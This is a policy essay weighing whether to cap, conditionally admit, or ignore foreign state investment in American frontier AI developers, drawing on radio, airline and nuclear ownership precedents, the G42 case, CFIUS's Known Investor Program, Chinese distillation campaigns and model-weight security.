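In February, Senators Warren and Kim (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense about reports that Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares through companies in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. SpaceX carried out an estimated 83 percent of spacecraft launches in 2024 and had just acquired xAI. The senators called the mere possibility of Chinese leverage over such a company an unacceptable risk, although they acknowledged that no public information shows how much of it Chinese investors own. They asked for a review under the Pentagon's rules on foreign influence over contractors and for a list of every investor with ties to an adversary country, but did not ask about investors from friendly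 states.

The clearest objections to ownership by friendly governments come from broadcasting. Paramount, which owns the CBS television network, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) this spring to let Saudi, Emirati and Qatari state funds hold 38.5 percent of its equity to help pay for its takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Representative Liccardo (2026) urged the FCC to refuse because of the scale, concentration and sovereign nature of the stakes. A group of senators also expressed serious concern about influence over news (U.S. Senate, 2026). That concern would apply about as strongly to a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics.

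Elly Rostoum's CEPA essay comes closest to a general argument about AI. To show why it matters who governs the developers, she cites the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The company refused to remove limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. If a company can decide what an army may do with its software, influence over that company is a defense matter. But the dispute involved no foreign shareholder, so it is better evidence for her point about private power than for a rule about foreign owners. Rostoum also considers America's embrace of foreign money more a political choice than a financial necessity, but she does not propose a ban or a cap.

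Other critics accuse Anthropic of a double standard. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the company had published a paper in May urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. Anthropic had partly answered this criticism a year earlier, when Wired obtained a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company would seek Gulf money. A spokesperson told Wired that the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil (*Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*). On that view, the location of the chips matters more than the source of the money, whereas supporters of exclusion think both matter.

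None of these critics asks Congress to cap foreign stakes in AI developers. The precedents for doing so come from older industries.

### German patents and British radio

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. An official called the Alien Property Custodian took charge of German-owned property, at first to hold it until the war ended, but in 1918 Congress let him sell it. The custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, argued that German chemical companies had used their American patents to hold back local rivals and their American offices as cover for spying. He auctioned Bayer's American business, including its name, for about $5.3 million. His office also sold some 4,500 chemical patents for less than $300,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new body that licensed them to American manufacturers. The Supreme Court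 upheld the patent sale in 1926, and in 1928 Congress agreed to return most of the property the government still held. Bayer did not recover full American rights to its own name until 1994, when it bought them back as part of a $1 billion deal.

Legal title to the seized patents did not give the new owners the know-how to use them. American chemists found many of the patents too vague to work from, and DuPont ended up hiring chemists away from Bayer. The seizures also targeted the property of a wartime enemy, so they are a precedent for excluding adversaries but a weak one for excluding friendly investors in peacetime.

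In 1919 the US Navy pushed British owners out of American radio, even though Britain was a friend. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) gives the navy's side. The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter of its day, and offered more than $3 million for 24 of them. Two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, appealed to the patriotism of General Electric's directors, warned them of a British monopoly over world communications, and persuaded them to break off the talks. That left General Electric with an expensive machine and no buyer, so it set up an American radio company to use it. British Marconi reluctantly sold its shares in its American subsidiary, partly because it believed Congress might pass a law against foreign control.

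The new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), kept the subsidiary's staff and stations. Its charter barred foreigners from serving as directors or officers, limited them to 20 percent of the voting stock, and required the words "Foreign Share Certificate" on the face of their shares. Bullard sat in on board meetings for the government. Howeth acknowledges that keeping the British out gave RCA a near-monopoly on American long-distance radio. The Justice Department sued RCA and its large shareholders in 1930, and a settlement two years later required General Electric to give up its shares.

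### Broadcasting, airlines and reactors

The broadcasting limits began as protection against wartime spies. Congress restricted foreign radio licenses in 1912 to keep foreign agents from transmitting messages, but set no percentage, according to the law review note *Changing Frequencies*. In 1927 it adopted the 20 percent limit already in RCA's charter, and in 1934 it extended the limits to holding companies. The result was two tiers, according to *Foreign Ownership Restrictions in Communications and "Cultural" Trade* (DiPaolo, 1996). Foreigners may hold at most 20 percent of a company that itself has a broadcasting license, and the FCC can't waive that limit. They may hold 25 percent of its parent company, or more if the FCC sees no harm to the public interest.

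The FCC began to relax the second limit in 1995 for telephone companies from countries that gave American companies similar access, and later extended this to broadcasters. DiPaolo, a State Department official, thought the limits no longer served their purpose, because they didn't cover cable and satellite television and propagandists no longer needed a radio transmitter. Sidak went further in *Foreign Investment in American Telecommunications* and called for repeal, arguing that the limits may never have served national security.

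In September 2026 FCC staff granted Paramount's request and approved indirect foreign holdings of up to 100 percent of the equity, without voting rights (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros*). The official who signed the decision accepted Paramount's assurance that the Gulf funds could not influence its stations. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, had asked for a vote of the full commission but did not get one. The decision is a serious problem for the claim that fixed rules resist lobbying, because the statute allowed exceptions and staff used them to raise a 25 percent benchmark to 100 percent. The claim holds only for limits that officials have no power to waive, such as the 20 percent one.

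American citizens must hold at least 75 percent of the votes in a U.S. airline, and its president and two-thirds of its directors must be citizens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment in the United States* (2013). Congress set the 75 percent figure in 1938 so that the military could count on civilian aircraft in wartime and foreign airlines could not get American routes by buying an American company. In 1991, when airlines were losing money and Northwest needed capital from the Dutch airline KLM, the Transportation Department let foreigners own up to 49 percent of an airline's equity, but the limit on votes remained.

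The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors but denied licenses to any company that a foreigner or foreign government owned, controlled or dominated. Congress wanted to keep nuclear material and know-how in American hands. The ban applied to allies too, and in 2013 regulators refused to license a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because EDF, a French state-controlled utility, owned the whole project. Congress relaxed the ban in 2024 because it wanted more reactors and allied companies had the money and experience to build them. Companies and governments from India and most members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, may now own American reactors if regulators find no security or safety objection.

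The 2024 law takes a middle course between excluding only adversaries and excluding everyone. If applied to AI developers, its country list would let in SoftBank and keep out MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority. It would also keep out Singapore's GIC and Temasek, although Singapore is a close security partner of the United States.

### How well the precedents fit

Like these industries, AI developers have military value, and there are few of them, as there were few long-distance radio companies in 1919. Still, none of the old limits would have kept MGX out of Anthropic, because Congress was worried about control and MGX's stake is too small to exceed them. Even SoftBank's 13 percent of OpenAI would fall below RCA's 20 percent limit, although the radio limits counted all foreign holders together, so OpenAI might come close once its other foreign investors were included. Keeping state funds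 out of AI developers altogether would require a stricter rule than the United States has applied to radio, airlines or nuclear power.

The old rules were also easier to enforce. A broadcaster, an airline and a reactor owner each need a federal license, and the agency that issues it can check who owns the company. An AI developer needs no license to train or sell a model, so Congress would have to regulate ownership of its shares directly or make the limit a condition of government contracts. A partial model for the second approach is a ban, described by the Congressional Research Service, that stops companies controlled by any foreign government, friendly or not, from taking over certain defense contractors. It covers contractors with access to specially protected secrets and those with more than $500 million in annual Pentagon prime contracts. But it does not cover minority stakes, and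 it does not apply if the CFIUS process lets the deal through.

When Congress debated limits on foreign ownership of radio stations in the 1920s, opponents said the limits were unnecessary because the government could seize foreign-owned stations in a war. That was a good argument about transmitters, but a foreign owner could keep a copy of model weights after a seizure, so on this point the case for exclusion is stronger for AI than it was for radio.

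The analogy is weakest on capital. The First World War had turned the United States from a debtor into a creditor, and a single industrial company could buy out the British stake in American radio. The limits on foreign ownership of airlines and reactors loosened once those industries ran short of domestic money. AI developers raise far larger sums than companies in any of these industries did, including $65 billion in one Anthropic round, so a cap on foreign ownership would face the same pressure to loosen from the start. That pressure would be much lower if the cap applied only to foreign governments, because private investors such as SoftBank would be exempt.

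### What a cap would look like

A cap designed to keep states out would have to be low. One version would limit each foreign state to 1 percent of a frontier developer's equity and all foreign states together to 5 percent, and would deny them board seats, observer seats and technical information whatever the size of their stake. MGX's stake in Anthropic is above 1.1 percent, so it would exceed the limit. Norway's sovereign wealth fund would probably exceed it too, because the fund buys small stakes in thousands of companies and typically owns slightly more than 1 percent of the largest American ones. Congress could exempt such funds, but each exemption would encourage lobbying for more.

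The cap should count equity as well as votes, because state funds often hold non-voting shares. The FCC already has a way to do this. In the FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026), the Saudi fund counts as holding 15.1 percent of the votes, equal to its share of the equity, although it has none.

Indirect holdings are harder to count. Suppose a fund owns 4 percent of a developer, a company controlled by state A manages the fund, and state B supplied 30 percent of its money. Counting only by who controls the manager would assign 4 percent to A and nothing to B, while counting only by who supplied the money would assign 1.2 percent to B (0.30 × 4) and might miss A. Applying both tests puts both states over the 1 percent limit. This counts some shares twice, but it prevents a state from avoiding the limit by hiring a private manager or by managing other people's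 money. Fund managers would have to disclose their state investors, and the reporting threshold would have to be much lower than in broadcasting, where companies generally need specific approval only for foreign holders above 5 percent.

Existing shareholders are the most awkward problem for a cap. Congress could let them keep their shares but forbid further purchases. Their percentages would then shrink as the developer issued new stock, though the stakes that prompted the law would remain for years. Or it could give them perhaps five years to sell, which would avoid the worst problems of a sudden forced sale. MGX's stake in Anthropic, for example, is too large to sell quickly without depressing the price. Broadcasters that exceed the FCC's foreign ownership limit can file a "remedial petition" for approval after the fact, according to Mondaq's *FCC reforms foreign ownership rules and filing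 processes*. A cap on AI stakes would need a firm deadline instead, because a petition process would bring back the case-by-case decisions that the cap's supporters want to avoid.

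## The case for admitting friendly foreign capital on conditions

Since February 2025, the United States has welcomed money from friendly states, including their sovereign wealth funds, and offered them easier access the further they keep from China. Supporters argue that developers need the money and that shared ownership ties undecided states to the American side. They also warn that money the United States refuses may go to its rivals.

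In the 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified seeking Middle Eastern investment by the company's need for capital. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He admitted that the returns would probably enrich dictators, and wanted purely financial investments that gave their holders no leverage. Few private investors can put billions into one company, and a single funding round can now raise tens of billions. But many investors join such rounds, so without MGX, Anthropic would more likely have accepted a lower valuation than run short of money. Now that it can sell shares to the public, it needs state funds even less.

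Another argument for admitting this capital is that it ties the investor's interests to those of the United States. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia cannot match American or Chinese developers at building frontier models, but they have capital, energy and a choice of partners. A state with billions of dollars in American developers loses money if a rival steals their secrets, and it loses future deals if Washington stops trusting it. In a May 2025 agreement, the Emirates also agreed to help finance data centers in the United States as powerful as those planned for Abu Dhabi. When the Commerce Department eased export controls on the Emirates in July 2026, their government welcomed the decision as a boost to trade, technology cooperation and defense (Ata, 2026, *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*).

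Such ties also give the investor some leverage over Washington. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Commerce justified the July decision partly by citing Emirati direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". (Official statistics put Emirati direct investment in the tens of billions, so the figure presumably includes other holdings or pledges.) Officials who consider the investment so important have a reason to overlook any misconduct by the investor.

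### Rewarding distance from China

President Trump's memorandum to his cabinet, the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), promises to ease restrictions on foreign investors in sensitive sectors in proportion to their "verifiable distance and independence" from the predatory investment practices of China and other adversaries. Investors from allied and partner countries are to get a fast track, provided they avoid partnering with adversaries. Any conditions should generally be concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date, instead of permanent and expensive obligations. The law firm Debevoise expected in *Trump's America First Investment Policy* (2025) that some investors might cut their Chinese holdings to qualify.

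Faster review gives passive investors in AI developers little reason to distance themselves from China. The memorandum also welcomes passive investment from "all foreign persons" without requiring that distance. If MGX's stake in Anthropic carries no special rights, CFIUS can't review it, so a faster review would not help MGX there. The incentive works on investors who want board seats, technical information or control, and on buyers of whole companies, such as data center operators. Emirati investors are among the most frequent filers with CFIUS, so they stand to gain from a faster process.

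### The Known Investor Program

In May 2025 the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, its version of the fast track. An investor would give CFIUS detailed information about itself before it had a deal to file, so officials could do much of the background work before a review began.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) contains draft criteria for joining the program. An investor must have submitted at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within twelve months. CFIUS must not have notified it in the past five years of a material misstatement or a material breach of a mitigation agreement. An investor is ineligible if its headquarters are in an adversary country, if an adversary government owns more than 10 percent of it or can appoint one of its directors, or if any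 of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country. The adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government of Venezuela.

Investors who pass this stage would answer a long questionnaire. They would report who owns more than 5 percent of them, who their limited partners are, how often they have used a veto over an American company in the past five years, and how their board representatives share what they learn. They would also describe their Chinese portfolio, the investments they plan in China over the next two years, and those they expect over the next five. CFIUS would learn much more about the people behind a private fund than any public filing reveals, though the answers would be confidential.

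The draft criteria are stricter about equipment than about investments. An investor that knowingly uses components from a company on Commerce's Entity List, an export blacklist that includes Huawei, cannot join, even if the only such equipment is one office router. A fund that owned 9 percent of a blacklisted Chinese AI developer could still apply. CFIUS would see the holding in the questionnaire and could weigh it when reviewing a deal, but the criteria would not require the fund to sell it.

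The benefits for a successful applicant are also unclear. Participation would not guarantee approval, and the Treasury asked the public which benefits to offer. CFIUS already approves about 70 percent of deals in the first phase of review and more than 90 percent overall, so most investors would save little time. The law firm Sidley doubted in *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) that the benefits would justify the work of applying. Pillsbury expects the program to help mainly frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) points out that the criteria are not formally limited to particular countries, so Emirati funds could still apply.

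The fast-track program has not started, but CFIUS has been piloting it with a sample of frequent filers since May 2025. CFIUS says neither the pilot nor the full program will change which deals it can review. In September 2026, an American official said the US expected to introduce the fast track in 2027 (Fitzgerald 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

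### G42 and its Chinese partners

American officials had already tried this approach on G42, one of MGX's two founders. The case is an imperfect test because G42 mainly wanted American chips and an American investor, whereas MGX wanted shares in American developers. But in both cases officials had to judge whether a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon would give up its Chinese partners in return for American technology.

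G42 did have Chinese partners. In 2020 it ran trials in the Emirates of a Covid-19 vaccine from Sinopharm, a Chinese state company, and opened a testing laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI. It built infrastructure with Huawei, and its investment fund bought shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry.

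By then the CIA was examining the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that the agency had sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Journal's investigation, says Gannon looked into G42's leadership, security practices and past dealings with Chinese surveillance companies. He then helped convey to Emirati officials what Washington wanted changed. Few investors will ever get such close scrutiny, but Gannon was not the ideal person to judge G42 after helping it meet Washington's demands.

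G42 told Washington and the public that it had chosen to work with the Americans over the Chinese. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company could not work with both, and two months later that it had sold its Chinese investments. It also began replacing its Chinese equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding security agreement, which they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement because the American and Emirati governments had helped to shape it.

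Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the G42 fund that held the Chinese investments. Lunate, like G42, belongs to Sheikh Tahnoon's business network. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 staff report from Senate Banking Democrats, cites press coverage suggesting that G42 was trying to disguise its ties to Beijing. The transfer is documented, but the motive is an allegation. G42's claim to have sold its holdings could be accurate even though they stayed within Tahnoon's network. The draft Known Investor Program has a similar gap. An applicant chooses which related companies to include, and its answers about China would mainly cover those companies, so a sister firm's Chinese holdings might never be disclosed.

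In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a more serious allegation. Citing unnamed sources, it said American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China's military had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye relayed the report, and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, described the technology as flight software. The Senate Democrats call the technology American, but Middle East Eye and FDD attribute it to G42. None of the underlying intelligence is public.

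If the report is true, G42 made the transfer before the Microsoft deal, so the transfer did not break the 2024 conditions. The Biden administration would also have supported the deal about two years after its intelligence agencies heard that G42 was helping China's missile program. Officials either thought the new conditions would prevent another such transfer or gave the intelligence too little weight.

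G42 has since offered more safeguards. In February 2026 it announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" for the secure use of American chips. The Senate Democrats object that the framework lets the company define its own standards. G42's subsidiary Core42 argued that the July decision to ease export controls would make AI more secure (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). No public evidence shows that G42 has passed American technology to China since April 2024. That is modestly encouraging, although the earlier transfer, if it happened, went unreported in the press for three years.

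### Saudi money in Zhipu

Supporters of closer cooperation with the United Arab Emirates argued that denying the country American technology would push it toward China. The equivalent claim about capital is that a fund turned away by an American developer will invest in a Chinese one.

At least one Gulf state has invested in both American and Chinese AI developers. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture capital arm of the state oil company Saudi Aramco, joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying it had helped modernize China's military. Humain, another Saudi company, has invested in the American developer xAI. The investments were legal and came from different companies, but the Saudi state is the main owner of both. Admitting a friendly state's capital to the American market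 therefore does not ensure that the state will stay out of Chinese AI.

The size of the investments also weakens the claim that refused money would go to China. Zhipu's round was about 0.6 percent of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026. Chinese developers raising rounds of that size could not have absorbed what the Gulf funds have put into American developers. Much of the refused money would probably have gone to projects at home in the Gulf or to Europe, where the Emirates and France have planned a data center campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion.

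Gulf governments are also limited in how far they can move away from China. *China and the Middle East* (2024), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that China was the largest trading partner of many countries in the region and bought 40 to 50 percent of its imported energy there. Chinese AI companies, robotaxi operators and manufacturers are expanding in Saudi Arabia, according to Warner's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The promise of faster reviews is unlikely to persuade a government to give up its main customer, though it may persuade a company to replace its Huawei equipment.

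### Can trusted status be bought or withdrawn?

The strongest objection to conditional admission is that officials may give trusted status to the wrong investor, either because they misjudge it or because it has paid someone. Middle East Eye reported that American intelligence had assessed that the United Arab Emirates hosted Chinese military personnel at a base. A former senior official told the outlet, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US."

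The allegation of payment concerns the stake in the Trump family's World Liberty Financial that Sheikh Tahnoon's side agreed to buy four days before the 2025 inauguration. The Senate Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the Emirates, including the clearance of G42's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras and the Known Investor pilot, which the Emirates had lobbied for. The Treasury announced the pilot less than a week after World Liberty, MGX and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance disclosed a $2 billion deal. That timing is weak evidence, because the president had already promised a fast track in a February memorandum, though the memorandum itself came only five weeks after the World Liberty purchase. The Democrats' report raises the "possibility" of an exchange of favors but does not prove one, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest. American cooperation with G42 began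 under President Biden, so the purchase can't explain all of that cooperation.

Supporters reply that Washington can withdraw trust from an investor who abuses it. It has done this to countries. In 2019 it expelled Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 fighter program for buying Russian air defense missiles, although Turkey had invested in the program and made parts for the aircraft. In 2020 it ended the special export treatment that Hong Kong had enjoyed. And in November 2026 it began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries because of the risk of diversion to China, with an exception for American companies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Commerce also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. (The same rule formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule, which should end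 the uncertainty over whether its entry for model weights makes new CFIUS filings mandatory.)

No investor has publicly lost trusted status in American screening. The Known Investor Program has no members yet, and none of the four countries whose investors are exempt from parts of CFIUS review (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) has lost its exemption. Withdrawing a shareholder's trusted status would also achieve less than removing Turkey from the F-35 program did, because Turkey never received its jets. A fund that lost its status would face slower reviews of new deals but would keep its existing shares and anything it had already learned.

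G42 may provide the first real test. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 will lose their license-free access to advanced chips on April 6, 2027 unless Commerce decides otherwise. They must become American by then or apply again, but the rule does not explain what becoming American would involve. G42 is considering selling shares to American investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). An expiry date is a sensible safeguard because officials must decide to renew a company's access rather than find the will to revoke it.

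## The case that ownership is the wrong thing to regulate

Exclusion and conditional admission both assume that a shareholder can get something from an AI developer that an outsider can't. Critics of both positions doubt this. A rival that wants a model's abilities can steal the weights, hire the people who trained the model, buy access, or train its own model on the original's outputs. Blocking an investor prevents none of this. The critics would rather regulate a developer's security, customers and exports, whoever owns the company.

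Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2024. *Lock Down the Labs*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays, argued that America's enormous spending on AI would be wasted if China could steal the weights or the main training methods. Much of the public evidence since then has concerned a cheaper method that requires no break-in.

### Training on a rival's answers

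Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, without access to the stronger model's weights. Researchers often use the technique legitimately, but American developers' terms of use forbid customers from copying their models this way.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu, which took Saudi money in 2024). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They called distillation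 the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot took three months at most.

Distillation is also far cheaper than buying shares. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, while one percent of Anthropic was worth about $17.5 billion at the end of its first day of trading.

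Some details in the advisory can't be right. It dates DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek's R1, which the distillation supposedly helped train, appeared in January 2025, before most of the listed American models existed. Later updates to R1 may partly explain this. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

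Other evidence supports the general accusation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google later documented similar attempts against Gemini. Large-scale distillation therefore almost certainly happened, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from it.

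Distillation is also a limited substitute for inside access. It can teach a model to imitate a released model, but it doesn't reveal how the developer trained the released model or what the developer plans to release next. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has questioned whether distilled models will keep up as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

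### Theft, hiring and ordinary purchases

An employee can take training methods out of a company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI files to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

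A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft conviction, which Ding is appealing. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is therefore weak evidence of state espionage, but it reflects poorly on Google's security, because a disorganized thief kept uploading files for about eleven months. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, along with a Chinese start-up investor called MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of these companies' shares or debt, so the only ownership restriction in the case applies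 to American investors in China.

A rival can also acquire know-how lawfully by hiring the people who have it. DuPont did this when it recruited Bayer's chemists after the First World War. California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

A rival can also become a customer. Constantin (2026), citing a *Financial Times* investigation, reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that OpenAI and Google have confirmed selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

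There is less public evidence on the theft of weights. The best-known leak, of Meta's first Llama model in 2023, happened after Meta had shared the weights with outside researchers.

### Security rules for every developer

RAND, an American research institute, gave this position much of its technical basis with a 2024 study on securing model weights. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. RAND thought developers could not reach the top level without years of work and government help. It advised them to keep fewer copies of the weights, store those copies on tightly controlled systems, and let fewer people use them.

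Developers have since adopted parts of this. In February 2025 Google DeepMind began using RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect models with dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. But Anthropic's own standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, the threats that most worry opponents of foreign ownership.

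Several writers think companies can't close that gap alone. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should take responsibility for the security of frontier developers instead of leaving it to business judgment. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* applies the argument to unreleased models, which rivals can't yet distill because they have no access to them. Stealing such a model's weights could wipe out much of its developer's lead.

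The remedies vary in how much they would compel. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, coordinate more closely with companies and set up channels for sharing information about attacks. None of these measures would restrict who may own a developer. The designation would not automatically widen CFIUS's jurisdiction, because Treasury regulations define critical infrastructure separately for CFIUS.

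*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stricter rules. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for models, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and set the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance. Because the safeguards would depend on how dangerous a model is, a developer with only American shareholders would have to meet the same standard as one partly owned by a Gulf fund.

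Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he described advanced chips and the tools for making them as the most important factor the United States can control. He asked Congress to tighten export controls on both, and to consider barring companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from using frontier models. He did not ask for limits on foreign shareholders in AI developers. Anthropic had begun seeking Gulf investment that year, so it had a commercial reason to prefer rules on chips and customers.

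American federal policy still leaves AI developers' security mostly voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a framework for cooperation between the government and developers but expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The export licenses that the Commerce Department required for two Anthropic models that month were a brief exception. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the machines they run on, whoever owns the company.

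### What an owner can get that a thief cannot

Defenders of ownership rules accept that these other routes exist, but reply that an owner may have lawful access to the same information. A board observer, for example, receives confidential papers before every meeting and can ask questions about them, without a thief's risk of detection and prison. How much investors learn this way is disputed, but such access matters most for training methods and unreleased models, which cannot be obtained by distillation.

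Owners may also influence a company's security rules. Shareholders usually elect the board, which approves the security budget and decides how much inconvenience researchers must accept. An investor who wanted weak security could vote for directors who thought strong security too expensive. A small shareholder would have little such influence at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the board. Outside examiners would reduce the danger at companies with ordinary voting, because a board could not lower a standard the government had set.

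A more serious problem for the critics is that theft and distillation give a foreign state only the technology. The state might also want a say over which customers the developer serves, where it builds data centers or what limits it puts on military use. If it can gain that influence by owning shares, better security for the weights will not prevent it.

### Anthropic's ownership rule for customers

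AI companies sometimes use ownership to decide which customers to accept. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and other unsupported regions to companies elsewhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Until then, a Chinese company could avoid the ban by using Claude through a subsidiary in another country.

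Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the change mainly to Chinese law, which can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services regardless of where its subsidiary operates or what its staff want. Anthropic also feared that such customers would use Claude to build products for China's military, or distill it to improve competing models. Chhabra later added that American models should not help Chinese AI platforms win customers around the world.

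Anthropic's announcement left open how to count indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software start-up. Multiplying the two figures gives a Chinese share of 36 percent, which is under the 50 percent limit. Treating a majority parent as owning everything its subsidiary owns, as CFIUS does for its mandatory filings, gives 60 percent. The second method fits the rule better, because Anthropic said it aimed to exclude companies under Chinese control and gave the 50 percent test only as an example.

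Notebookcheck's *Anthropic blocks Chinese owned firms from using Claude models under new terms* put the rule's expected revenue loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule has also been hard to enforce. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which relays a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that Ant Financial, ByteDance and other Chinese companies kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud providers and employees' personal accounts. Anthropic responded by increasing monitoring and closing more accounts. An ownership test can identify the customers a company should refuse, but finding those who hide who they are takes security work.

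The rule offers only limited support for investment screening. It is based on the assumption that a majority owner can give a subsidiary orders, which an investor with 2 percent of a developer cannot do. It also applies only to Anthropic's customers, so it would not stop a Chinese fund from buying Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq.

### Two invented developers

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models. A has weak security and no foreign shareholders. B has strong security, but a foreign fund owns 10 percent of its shares and has an observer on its board. CFIUS can review the fund's stake in B but has no jurisdiction over A, even though A's weights are much easier to steal.

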